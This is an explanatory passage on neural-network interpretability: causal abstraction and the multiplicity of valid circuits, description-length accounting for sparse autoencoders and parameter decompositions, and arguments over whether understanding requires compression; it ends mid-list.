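Ablation tests whether a part matters without testing what it represents. To test what it represents, researchers propose an algorithm and check whether the network's internal values behave like the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues explain in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some mapping connects the two so that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. This resembles Barbiero and colleagues' inference equivariance, but it replaces the reader with an algorithm and adds deliberate changes to the test.

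The standard score is interchange intervention accuracy. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we propose that it calculates (*a* + *b*) + *c*, storing *a* + *b* in a particular group of neurons. We run the network on a source input and record the activations of that group. Then we run it on a base input, replacing that group's activations with the recorded ones, and check whether the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. The score is the share of swaps for which the two agree.

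If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 7), the swap changes *a* + *b* from 3 to 9 in the algorithm, so the answer should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. The table shows four such swaps in three networks, each of which stores something different in the chosen group of neurons.

| Base | Source | Algorithm's answer | Group stores *a* + *b* | Group stores *b* + *c* | Group stores *a* |
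|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 7) | 12 | 12 | 13 | 9 |
| (2, 2, 1) | (3, 1, 2) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| (5, 1, 2) | (2, 4, 2) | 8 | 8 | 11 | 5 |
| (3, 2, 4) | (1, 2, 6) | 7 | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| | | **Accuracy** | 100% | 25% | 25% |

All three networks add correctly, so a test of ordinary outputs could not tell them apart. The swaps distinguish them, although the other two networks each match once by coincidence.

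In real networks, a variable is often spread over many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers therefore apply a reversible transformation to a whole layer, swap some of the transformed values, and reverse the transformation. They usually find the transformation by training it to make the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's. Most researchers allow only linear transformations, such as rotations, because they assume that networks store information along directions.

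### Two algorithms in one network

A perfect score on this test does not rule out other algorithms. A fourth network calculates *a* + *b* and *b* + *c* in separate groups of neurons, adds the results, and subtracts *b*. On the base input (1, 2, 3), it calculates 3 + 5 − 2 = 6. If we replace the first group's values with those from the source input (4, 5, 7), the output is 9 + 5 − 2 = 12, as (*a* + *b*) + *c* predicts. If we replace the second group's values instead, the output is 3 + 12 − 2 = 13, as *a* + (*b* + *c*) predicts. The same holds for any inputs, so both algorithms score 100%, although neither describes the whole calculation.

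Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it on XOR, a logical operation that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler operations produce XOR, such as "*A* or *B*, but not both" or "*A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*".

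In one search, Méloux and colleagues started with circuits. They tested every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical operation consistent with its inputs and activations, and found 45,543 valid interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit. In the other search, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

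As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because it left fewer spare neurons, but the reduction levelled off at about four operations.

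XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so incompatible explanations of these networks have few chances to predict different outputs, even with the random noise that the researchers added. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. It is therefore unlikely that only XOR networks have many valid explanations, but this result doesn't show how many a large language model would have.

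### Any algorithm, with a flexible enough mapping

Sutter and colleagues proved a more general result. If researchers may use any reversible transformation, however complicated, then every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, under a few assumptions. The two main assumptions are that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and that, at each layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output. The others are that the inputs can be listed and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.

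The result holds because a complicated transformation can act as a lookup table. If a layer keeps all inputs distinct, its activations identify the input. The transformation can therefore compute the value of the algorithm's variable and, after a swap, produce activations that make the network give the required answer. The algorithm then matches because the transformation itself performs the algorithm's computation.

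Experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. Sutter and colleagues studied the task of choosing between two names, using a simple algorithm that first identifies the order in which the names appear. They trained transformations to align this algorithm with Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a non-linear transformation, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so the algorithm could not have been a description of how they did the task. Random networks therefore undermine this score, as they did the judges' scores.

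Linear transformations gave more sensible results. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. An eight-layer non-linear transformation was nearly perfect throughout. But some features may not be stored linearly, so a linear test could miss them, while a test that allows any transformation can find anything. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They are inclined to trust the linear result here, but admit that they have no formal justification. The linear transformation sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so it may have learned some of the task too.

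A further experiment weakens the result's practical importance. When Sutter and colleagues tested the transformations on names they had not been trained on, accuracy was low, as it would be for a lookup table. The theorem shows that a perfect mapping exists, but it does not establish whether anyone could use limited data to learn one that also works on new cases.

### Different circuits in language models

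Researchers can't search a language model exhaustively, but they can look for counterexamples. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for one circuit in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. On the task with two names, they found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections that each produced the right name every time, with everything else set to zero. The circuits shared only 96 connections, about 4% of those in either. Both were also small, and complete in the sense that removing either one reduced the rest of the model to guessing.

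This last fact makes it harder to treat the two circuits as independent mechanisms. When the researchers removed the first circuit, 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place, yet the model could no longer do the task. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial or connections outside the second circuit interfere with it. In both cases, the second circuit's success on its own does not establish that the full model uses it to do the task.

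Across 20 searches, the circuits had only 11 connections in common, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. Chen and colleagues reject the idea that these 11 are a shared core, even though they achieved over 90% accuracy by themselves. They reduced the 11 to three connections that were right 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%. When they separated the sentences by the order of the names, they also found working circuits that included none of the three.

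One proposed explanation is partly that there are so many possible circuits. GPT-2 has over 32,000 connections in this description, so the number of possible circuits has thousands of digits. A circuit passes if it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, and many different sets of connections can do that. A stricter test supports this explanation. With one search method, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6% when they only had to favor the right name, but by 34% when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

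Yavuz's second experiment changed individual neurons while models answered two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. The interpretability company Goodfire had reported that removing 18 neurons made a larger model answer "Simba" instead. Yavuz asked how many neurons such a change requires. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, he selected 12 neurons for each question and set them to the values they took when the model answered only the first step. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while changing random neurons never did.

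A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested them all. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that could change the answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original preference for the right answer was weak and in 4 of the 13 where it was strong, though Yavuz chose the dividing line between weak and strong after seeing some of the data.

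Separate subsets can be part of the same mechanism. Suppose the model prefers Scar by 3 points and each of six neurons can reduce that preference by 1.1 points. Any three of them together change the answer, so there are 20 smallest subsets, and 10 pairs of these subsets share no neurons. A single list of each neuron's contribution accounts for all of them. Yavuz's neurons behaved somewhat like this, since adding up their individual effects predicted the effects of subsets fairly well. In such cases, much of the ambiguity comes from asking which neurons are enough to change the answer instead of how much each one contributes.

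### Defensible choices, different conclusions

Different circuits would matter less if researchers drew the same conclusion from them. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether they do. The question matters in practice because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how their systems work, and a circuit-based account would be of little use if a second competent analyst would file a different one.

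Mahale also used GPT-2 and the task with two names, and set the analysis plan in advance. The study varied seven choices: the circuit search method, the ablation method, the type of altered prompt, the scoring method, the threshold, the prompt wording, and the sample of prompts. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule then converted each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or widely distributed.

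The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of combinations. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) attributed the behaviour to early layers and a distributed circuit. The second most common (28.5%) attributed it to late layers and a sparse circuit. Holding the scoring method constant, the most influential choice, reduced disagreement only to 59.4%.

Much of this disagreement reflects circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and dropped size from the statement, disagreement fell to 27.1%. Random circuits of matching size disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the search had found something about the model. But two analysts would still disagree more than a quarter of the time about roughly where in the network the behaviour occurs.

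The study covers one small model and one task. Its results also include many poor circuits. About a third had only 10 connections, and the smallest circuits chose the right name barely more often than chance. These small circuits could qualify because one scoring method was based on the damage done by removing a circuit, and that method accounted for about half of the circuits in the results. Disagreement between two circuits is less troubling when only one of them does the task.

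### Whether the multiplicity can be reduced or tolerated

Researchers can respond to these results by restricting the mapping between network and algorithm. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear transformations where researchers have reason to think the relevant features are linear. Testing on new inputs, such as new names, also helps because it exposes mappings that have memorised their answers. Neither step guarantees a single explanation, since two algorithms fit the fourth adding network perfectly on every input without any transformation. Researchers could also prefer the shortest faithful explanation, but in Méloux and colleagues' experiments simplicity alone did not narrow the candidates to one.

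Others would require an explanation to pass several tests. Méloux and colleagues point out that strict causal abstraction must account for all of a network's states, and that researchers should justify leaving any part out. This would help with the adding network, where swapping both groups of neurons at once gives 9 + 12 − 2 = 19. Neither algorithm can predict that result because each has a variable for only one of the groups.

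Adding criteria can also exclude every candidate. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes that a circuit should be consistent, with mostly the same parts recurring across examples of a task, and specific, meaning it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks. In five language models, circuits made of large components were consistent but not specific. Ablating one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit did. Circuits made of single neurons were specific but not consistent. A circuit of either kind might pass a faithfulness test and still explain little about how the model does the task in general.

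A more lenient view is that the different circuits are versions of one explanation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that required copying a word from earlier in a sequence. They varied how common the words were, which changed the circuits but apparently not the computation. Connections found with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the word-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to follow two distinct rules. The tests distinguished the rules, but they could still have missed very small differences or differences inside a single component.

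Mahale objects that the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* were not interchangeable in this way. At every size, two circuits were right on the same examples hardly more often than chance would predict from their individual accuracies. This is a fair objection to assuming that all circuits for a task are equivalent, but it does not refute Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose circuits all came from a single method and mostly had high accuracy. Researchers have to check equivalence case by case, by testing each circuit on the inputs that produced the others.

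It may also be possible to build models whose explanations are easier to test for faithfulness. Testing is hard partly because ablation can put a network into a state unlike any it encountered in training, so a bad result may reflect the damage rather than a flaw in the explanation. Miller and colleagues note this risk when activations are replaced with zeros or random noise. Developers can reduce it by making removal a normal part of training, for example by training a text classifier on passages with random words masked. If someone later claims that certain words determined a classification, researchers can mask those words and trust the change in output, because the model has learned to handle gaps.

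Such a faithfulness-measurable model makes the test fairer, but its scope is narrow. Masking words shows which parts of the input mattered, but not what the network did with them. Two different sets of words may each be enough for the same classification, so passing the test does not guarantee that an explanation is unique. The method also requires control over training, so it cannot help someone who has to explain an existing model.

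### Conclusions that do not need a unique explanation

How much non-uniqueness matters depends on the claim. It does not affect reports of what an intervention did. In Yavuz's experiment, changing certain neurons made the models prefer "Simba", and this remains true even though changing other neurons has the same effect. In the fourth adding network, raising the stored value of *a* + *b* by one raises the output by one, whichever algorithm someone uses to explain it.

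Researchers can also rely on what all the acceptable explanations share. In nine of Yavuz's cases, any two subsets of the 12 neurons he selected had at least one neuron in common if both changed the answer. Comparisons can also be reliable. Mahale's circuits agreed with each other more than random circuits of the same size did, even though no single account of the behaviour was stable.

Claims about what a network does not do are much more vulnerable. A circuit that passes every test is one set of parts that can do the task, but the parts outside it may be able to do the task too. Suppose developers find and disable a circuit that a model uses to give instructions for making a weapon. If the explanation were unique, they could expect the ability to disappear. Since it may not be, they have to test the altered model directly, including after further training, which might bring another route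 into use.

Similarly, a researcher is justified in claiming that a network uses one algorithm and not another only if they have carried out an intervention for which the two algorithms predict different results. Testing the network on ordinary sums could not distinguish (*a* + *b*) + *c* from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and swapping one group of neurons at a time would have confirmed whichever algorithm the researcher proposed first.

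## Measuring the length of an explanation in bits

When several explanations of a network pass the same tests, a researcher can choose the shortest, but this requires a fair way to measure length. Counting components works poorly because one component can be far more complicated than another. The minimum description length principle, from statistics, measures length in bits instead. It also adds bits for errors, so a short explanation that gets many things wrong can still have a high total.

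Imagine that a sender wants to transmit data to a receiver in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a model of the data, then sends the corrections that the receiver needs to recover the data exactly. The total length is

*L*(data) = *L*(model) + *L*(data | model),

where the last term is the length of the data for someone who already has the model. The best model is the one with the smallest total. For example, suppose the data are 1,000 ones and zeros that alternate, apart from three exceptions. Sending them directly takes 1,000 bits. If the rule "alternate, starting with zero" takes 20 bits and locating each exception takes about 10, the total is only about 50. A more complicated rule that also covered the exceptions would be better only if it took fewer than 50 bits.

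### A worked example

Suppose a layer of a language model outputs 768 numbers for each token. At 8 bits per number, sending one activation directly takes 6,144 bits.

Suppose a sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of 20 entries from a dictionary of 16,384. There are about 2^219 ways to choose 20 entries from 16,384, so it takes about 219 bits to identify which 20 were used. Recording their strengths at 8 bits each takes another 160 bits. The total is 379 bits, about a sixteenth of the original length.

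The receiver also needs the dictionary, which contains 16,384 × 768 numbers and takes about 100 million bits. Since the autoencoder saves 5,765 bits on each activation, the total savings exceed the size of the dictionary after about 17,500 activations, or roughly 13,000 words of text.

This calculation assumes that the autoencoder reconstructs every activation perfectly. If it instead leaves 10% of the variance unexplained, the typical error is about a third as large as the typical original number, since the square root of 0.1 is 0.32. If the errors have the same shape of distribution as the original numbers, each error takes about 1.7 fewer bits to send than an original number at the same precision. Correcting all 768 numbers therefore takes about 4,868 bits, far more than the explanation itself.

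| Unexplained variance | Entries and strengths | Corrections | Total bits per activation | Activations needed to pay for the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 379 | 0 | 379 | 17,500 |
| 1% | 379 | 3,593 | 3,972 | 46,000 |
| 10% | 379 | 4,868 | 5,247 | 112,000 |
| 50% | 379 | 5,760 | 6,139 | 20 million |

If the receiver can tolerate the errors, the sender can leave out the corrections. But the sender could then send the original numbers less precisely too. If those numbers vary independently and follow a bell curve, an ideal code can send them with a 10% error in about 1,276 bits. The autoencoder uses 379 bits, which saves 897, the same as when the sender corrects every error. Comparing 379 bits with the full 6,144 would greatly overstate the saving.

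### Why the sparsest description may not be the shortest

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing between sparse autoencoders by description length. They call the autoencoder with the shortest description at a given level of error an MDL-SAE. Developers usually want as few active entries as possible, and a larger dictionary generally helps because it can contain more specialised entries. In the extreme case, a dictionary with a separate entry for every activation in the dataset reconstructs each one perfectly using a single active entry, but it is just a lookup table.

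Counting bits penalises this because naming an entry takes longer when there are more to choose from. If *k* entries are active, the dictionary has *D* entries and each strength takes *B* bits, the description takes at most about

*k* × (*B* + log₂ *D*) bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues applied this formula to existing autoencoders for GPT-2. With 65 active entries out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, the description takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 bits for sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly at 7 bits each. They report 13,993 bits for a lookup table covering every possible sequence of 128 tokens, but they got this figure by multiplying the 7 bits of precision by the 1,999 bits needed to name an entry. The formula adds these numbers, which gives 2,006 bits.

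The autoencoder still has the shortest of the three descriptions, but its lead over the lookup table is much smaller. The best reason to reject the lookup table is that its dictionary would need about 10^602 entries. The formula leaves out the dictionary's size because the dictionary is counted only once, so its size becomes negligible with enough data. But the size of a dictionary that grows with the data never becomes negligible.

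Description length also gives a criterion for feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Some autoencoders have dozens of entries for the letter "P" in different contexts. Suppose two features are each present in 10% of activations. An autoencoder can have one entry for each feature, or three entries, one for the first feature alone, one for the second alone and one for both together. The table gives the average number of active entries and the average number of bits to specify which entries are active, using an ideal code for each entry.

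| How often both features are present | Active entries, two-entry version | Active entries, three-entry version | Bits, two-entry version | Bits, three-entry version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of activations | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of activations | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The three-entry version always has fewer active entries, so a developer who considers only sparsity will prefer it. But its description is shorter only when the features often occur together. If they occur together only by chance, as in the first row, a separate entry for the combination wastes bits.

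Sparsity and description length also give different results for hierarchies. Every bird is an animal, so a sender can first say whether the "animal" entry is active, and say whether "bird" is active only if "animal" is. A bird then activates two entries instead of one, but this method never takes more bits than using separate entries for birds and other animals.

### Independent additivity and the test on handwritten digits

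The shortest description of some activations might be as unreadable as a compressed computer file. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition that they call independent additivity. The explanation of several features together must be approximately the sum of their separate explanations:

*e*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …) ≈ *e*(*z*₁) + *e*(*z*₂) + ….

For example, someone who understands "big" and "blue" separately should be able to understand "big blue ball" without learning a special meaning for the combination. A dictionary of 25,000 entries has over 300 million pairs, too many for anyone to learn a separate meaning for each. Ordinary sparse autoencoders can meet the condition because they reconstruct an activation by adding up dictionary directions. So can hierarchies like the one for animals and birds, if a reader treats each hierarchy as a unit. A decoder that combines entries in more complicated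 ways might give a shorter description but would not meet the condition. The condition comes from assumptions about what people can keep in mind and does not follow from counting bits alone.

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained new autoencoders only for MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They fixed a level of reconstruction error and trained autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and numbers of active entries to reach it. They then rounded the strengths to about 5 bits, since rounding further would noticeably increase the error, and calculated each description length from how often each value occurred.

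Autoencoders with small dictionaries and many active entries learned small fragments of digits. Those with large dictionaries and few active entries learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. The shortest description came from an autoencoder between these extremes, whose features looked like pen strokes that could appear in several digits. This is encouraging because strokes are a natural way to describe handwriting. But the researchers judged the features by looking at a sample of them, and did not test whether readers understood strokes better than fragments or whole digits. The experiment also provides little evidence about language models, where nobody knows in advance what the equivalent of a stroke would be.

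### Later bit counts for activations

Later work adopts the idea but counts different things. For sparse autoencoders, Ayonrinde and Jaburi count only the bits needed to describe the active entries. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) also treats the autoencoder as a code, but measures the length of a message by its number of active entries. It assumes that the sender and receiver already share the dictionary, so a larger dictionary adds nothing to the length.

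Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, include the bits needed to describe the dictionary, spread over the activations it describes, and the bits needed to correct the remaining error. They used this fuller count to ask whether a feature should be a single direction. Their autoencoders group directions into blocks that switch on as a whole, and the strengths within a block show where an activation lies in a small space, such as the possible orientations of a curve. This can save bits because the sender names one block instead of several entries. If 16,384 directions form 4,096 blocks of four, for example, naming a block takes 12 bits, while naming four directions separately takes up to 56.

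The drawback is that the sender has to give all four strengths, even when one would be enough. Larger blocks improve reconstruction, so reconstruction alone cannot determine the right size. For activations from the vision model DINOv3, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions, and the best sizes were two to four dimensions. Fel and colleagues also built artificial data from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. Their autoencoders recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which split the shapes across many entries.

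### Describing the weights instead

A short description of a network's activations can leave out how the weights produced them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed describing the weights instead. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, divides a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. A component can include weights from many neurons and layers. The aim is for each input to need only a few simple components, so a researcher can ignore the rest.

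They measure a component's simplicity by its rank. A matrix of rank one reads one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. Every matrix is a sum of such matrices, and its rank is the smallest number of them required. The description length for an input is

bits = sum over the active components of (log₂ *C* + *α* × rank),

where *C* is the number of components and *α* is the number of bits charged for each unit of rank.

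Suppose there are 1,024 components, so naming one takes 10 bits, and *α* is 8. Two active components of rank one take 2 × (10 + 8) = 36 bits to describe. Merging them into one component of rank two reduces this to 10 + 2 × 8 = 26 bits, but the description takes all 26 bits even when the network uses only half of the merged component. If the network uses each half on 10 inputs, merging saves bits only if it uses both halves together on at least 7 inputs. The result also depends on *α*. If *α* is zero, the shortest description is a single component containing the whole network, and if *α* is very large, every component has rank one.

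Standard training methods cannot minimise this formula directly, because the number of active components and their ranks change in jumps. Braun and colleagues therefore minimise three substitutes:

- Faithfulness is the average squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components.
- Minimality is the difference between the original output and the output when only the *k* most important components are present. The method estimates importance from how sensitive the output is to small changes in the weights.
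- Simplicity is a smooth approximation to the total rank of the active components.

The tests used small networks whose correct components the researchers thought they knew. One network compressed five inputs into two numbers and then tried to recover the inputs, so each input should have its own component. The method found components that pointed in almost exactly the right directions (cosine similarity 0.998) but were about 10% too small. Another network computed 100 functions with only 50 neurons, and the method found a component for each function. It made more mistakes when the neurons were in two layers, with more components covering two functions instead of one.

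The method was impractical for larger networks. Each component took up as much memory as the entire network, and the results were good only for a narrow range of settings. One of those settings was the number *k*, which nobody would know in advance for a real model.

### Testing components by removing them at random

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed both problems. Its method divides each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, which take much less memory and need no separate penalty for rank. It also replaces *k* with a small network that predicts the importance *g* of each piece on each input, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between *g* and 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 can be scaled by anything from 0 to 1.

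The objective has four terms. The first, as before, requires the pieces to add up to the network's weights. The second and third require the output to stay the same under this random weakening, both when it affects all the matrices at once and when it affects one at a time. The fourth is the sum of *g*^*p* over all pieces, for some positive power *p*, which pushes predicted importance towards zero.

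Random weakening prevents a form of cheating. Someone could invent a separate component for every training input, each giving the right output on that input alone, and add one more to make the total match the network's weights. Each input would then need only one component, but the components would not explain how the network works. Under random weakening, components invented for other inputs would often be present and disrupt the output.

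On the network with five inputs, the new method found the right directions and almost exactly the right sizes. It also succeeded on a three-layer network where the earlier method had failed. But the two methods disagreed about the network with 50 neurons. The earlier method had divided the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs into about 100 components, one for each function, while the new one treated the whole matrix as a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues believe the earlier result was wrong because *k* was badly chosen. They also acknowledge that they had not been sure which answer to expect, so the correct decomposition was not fully known even for this toy network.

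### Decomposing a language model

In May 2026, the same line of work reached a complete, though small, language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They found that random weakening was too gentle a test, because it could miss rare combinations of pieces that badly damaged the output. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, also searches for the most damaging combinations. Its objective has five terms:

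| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when an optimiser weakens unimportant pieces in the most damaging way it can find |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output when the method weakens unimportant pieces at random |
| Importance minimality | The sum of *g*^*p* over all pieces |
| Frequency minimality | The same sum, with each piece multiplied by log₂(1 + its total importance across a batch of text) |
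| Leftover weights | The squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the pieces |

The frequency term addresses a weakness of rank as a measure of simplicity. A single rank-one piece can contain two unrelated calculations that the model uses on different inputs. Separating them does not reduce the number of active pieces, so it doesn't lower the importance term, but it does lower the frequency term. A piece that is fully important on 512 tokens contributes about 4,610 before averaging, while two pieces that are each important on 256 tokens together contribute about 4,100.

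Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this term largely by trial and error, but they also justify it in terms of bits. The more often a model uses a piece, the more total damage rounding errors in that piece do, so its numbers need greater precision. If the damage grows with the square of the rounding error, a piece used four times as often needs rounding errors half as large, which takes one more bit per number.

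The method could use up to 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000, with an average of 205 active per token. A language model asked to pick the odd example out of a set of inputs did about as well with these pieces as with features from standard transcoders, once the researchers excluded pieces of very low importance. The method also produced much less feature splitting. When the researchers varied the maximum number of pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the 10,000 above), while the transcoders used more features as their dictionaries grew.

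The decomposition was far from exact. The original model's prediction error was 2.71. The error was 2.72 with all the pieces present but 2.94 with only the important ones, about the same as the original model's after 12% of its training. Deliberate attacks did much more damage. The KL divergence, a measure of the difference between the two models' predictions, was 0.83 after an optimiser had spent 20 steps searching for harmful combinations, and 40.2 after 320 steps. Deleting all the model's weight matrices gives about 67.

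Bushnaq and colleagues consider this too fragile, but they don't think a decomposition should survive every attack. Interference from the unused parts of a network usually cancels out, but an attacker can keep only the interference in one direction, producing a large change from parts that hardly matter in normal use. How much robustness to require is still an open question.

### Which object should have a short description

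Specifying which 205 of the 10,000 pieces are active takes about 1,440 bits per token if the receiver already has the pieces. A receiver without them also needs their contents. Each piece contains at least 1,536 numbers, so the contents of 205 pieces take at least 2.5 million bits at 8 bits per number. The full set of pieces contains between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with about 28 million in the matrices they replace. The method shortens the description of the part of the network that matters for one token, but it may not shorten the description of the whole network.

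The 2026 paper accounts for both kinds of receiver when it groups pieces into larger components. Its formula is similar to the January 2025 formula, with one term for naming the active components and another for their ranks. The first term matters to someone who studies many inputs with the same dictionary, and the second to someone who has to examine the weights behind a single output. The setting *α*, which the researchers did not tune carefully, determines how much each term counts. They rarely used the groups because most individual pieces were already fairly easy to interpret.

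They also make the more basic concession that a short list of the weights involved is "merely a proxy measure" for a short description of the computation. Researchers want to understand the computation, meaning the steps that turn an input into an output. If two active pieces write to different neurons, a reader can work out the effect of each separately. If both write to the same neuron, and that neuron outputs zero whenever its total input is negative, the effect of one piece depends on the other. The list of active pieces is equally long in both cases, but the second computation takes longer to explain. With 205 active pieces, about 21,000 pairs might interact in this way.

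Early measurements suggest that the pieces interact more simply than they could in the worst case, but Bushnaq and colleagues do not regard this as strong evidence. They also say they lack a general measure of how simple a piece's computation is. Without one, a decomposition with a shorter description may still involve a more complicated computation. Even a shorter description of the computation itself might not be easier to understand.

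### What the number of bits depends on

The description length of a chosen object still depends on the code, the precision, the tolerated error and the data. For example, the GPT-2 autoencoder's 1,405 bits include the order of the 65 active entries, which carries no information. A code that ignores the order takes about 1,100 bits. If the receiver knows how often each entry is active, the sender can save more bits by giving common entries shorter codewords.

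Reducing the precision of the strengths from 7 bits to 5 would save another 130 bits but increase the error. The error matters most when comparing the autoencoder with the raw activations. The autoencoder explained 93% of the variance, while the 5,376 bits describe the raw activations without that loss. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this is slightly unfair, but it makes a large difference. An ideal code can send 768 numbers with an error of 7% of their variance in at most about 1,470 bits on average. At equal error, the autoencoder's description is perhaps a quarter shorter than that of the raw activations, rather than nearly three quarters shorter.

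The measured length depends on the kind of text and how much of it there is. An autoencoder trained on web pages may need more active entries to describe legal contracts equally well, so the same dictionary can give different lengths for different texts. At 7 bits per number, the GPT-2 dictionary itself takes about 134 million bits. If it saves 370 bits per token, the savings exceed the dictionary's length only after about 360,000 tokens. For a single prompt of 128 tokens, sending the raw activations with the same error would take fewer than 200,000 bits, so the shortest description would not use the dictionary.

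## Whether understanding requires compression

Researchers can measure the length of an explanation in bits without knowing whether a reader needs a short one. People who claim that understanding requires compression can mean different things, depending on how they answer four questions:

- Must an explanation be shorter than the network it explains?
- If two explanations are equally faithful, is the shorter one always better?
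- In whose language should we measure the length?
- May an explanation leave out detail in order to be shorter?

Whether an explanation must be shorter than the network it explains depends partly on the network's size. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 67 million parameters. Reading one per second without a break would take about two years, so any explanation a person could take in has to be shorter. For a tiny network, even a one-sentence description can be longer than the network. The network that Méloux and colleagues trained on XOR has about 25 weights, or 200 bits at 8 bits each. The sentence "It outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1" takes 304 bits as ordinary computer text, and it doesn't describe the mechanism. A code designed for English could get the sentence below 200 bits, so which is longer depends on the code.

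### Understanding as compression

The most direct argument that understanding requires compression comes from philosophy. *Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) argues that understanding consists in compression. On this account, a person who understands a subject has a small representation of it and can generate further information from that representation. One person understands the subject better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information from a shorter, accurate representation.

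Wilkenfeld gives the example of a fellow student who memorised a long proof about a system of logic for an exam. If the student had forgotten one step in the middle, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers the general strategy and the rules of the system, and can work out the steps from those. Both could write out the proof, but the logician has less to remember and can use the same knowledge to prove other things.

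Wilkenfeld also argues that a person's understanding of a complicated subject must be simpler than the subject itself, because it has to fit in their mind. This is convincing for large networks, but it limits only what readers keep in mind, and they may be able to consult a much longer text. His definition is also comparative, so it sets no minimum amount of compression. His six-year-old daughter knows that he was late because a meeting ran long. He accepts that she may have some understanding of why, although she has no compressed information to unpack. His spouse understands it better because she can infer more from the same fact.

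In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) reply that compression is a consequence of understanding. They hold that a person understands a subject by having a mental model of how its parts are related. The person can use the model to predict things, which then don't need to be stored separately. *Compressing Graphs* combines the two views by treating the content of understanding as a compressible graph of connections. All three accounts link understanding closely to compression, but on Queloz and Beckmann's view a short description of a subject may have little to do with understanding it.

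### Checking every case

Barbiero and colleagues offer a mathematical argument based on their definition of interpretability, under which a reader and a model must reach matching conclusions. With *D* yes-or-no inputs, a full check has to cover 2^*D* cases. They prove a theorem that the check takes fewer than exp(*D*) steps if and only if there is a smaller set of *K* variables, called concepts, that meets three conditions:

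- The concepts keep the information in the inputs that is relevant to the output.
- Once we know the concepts, the other inputs provide no further information about the output.
- Each concept, and the output, has a translation that applies to the same objects.

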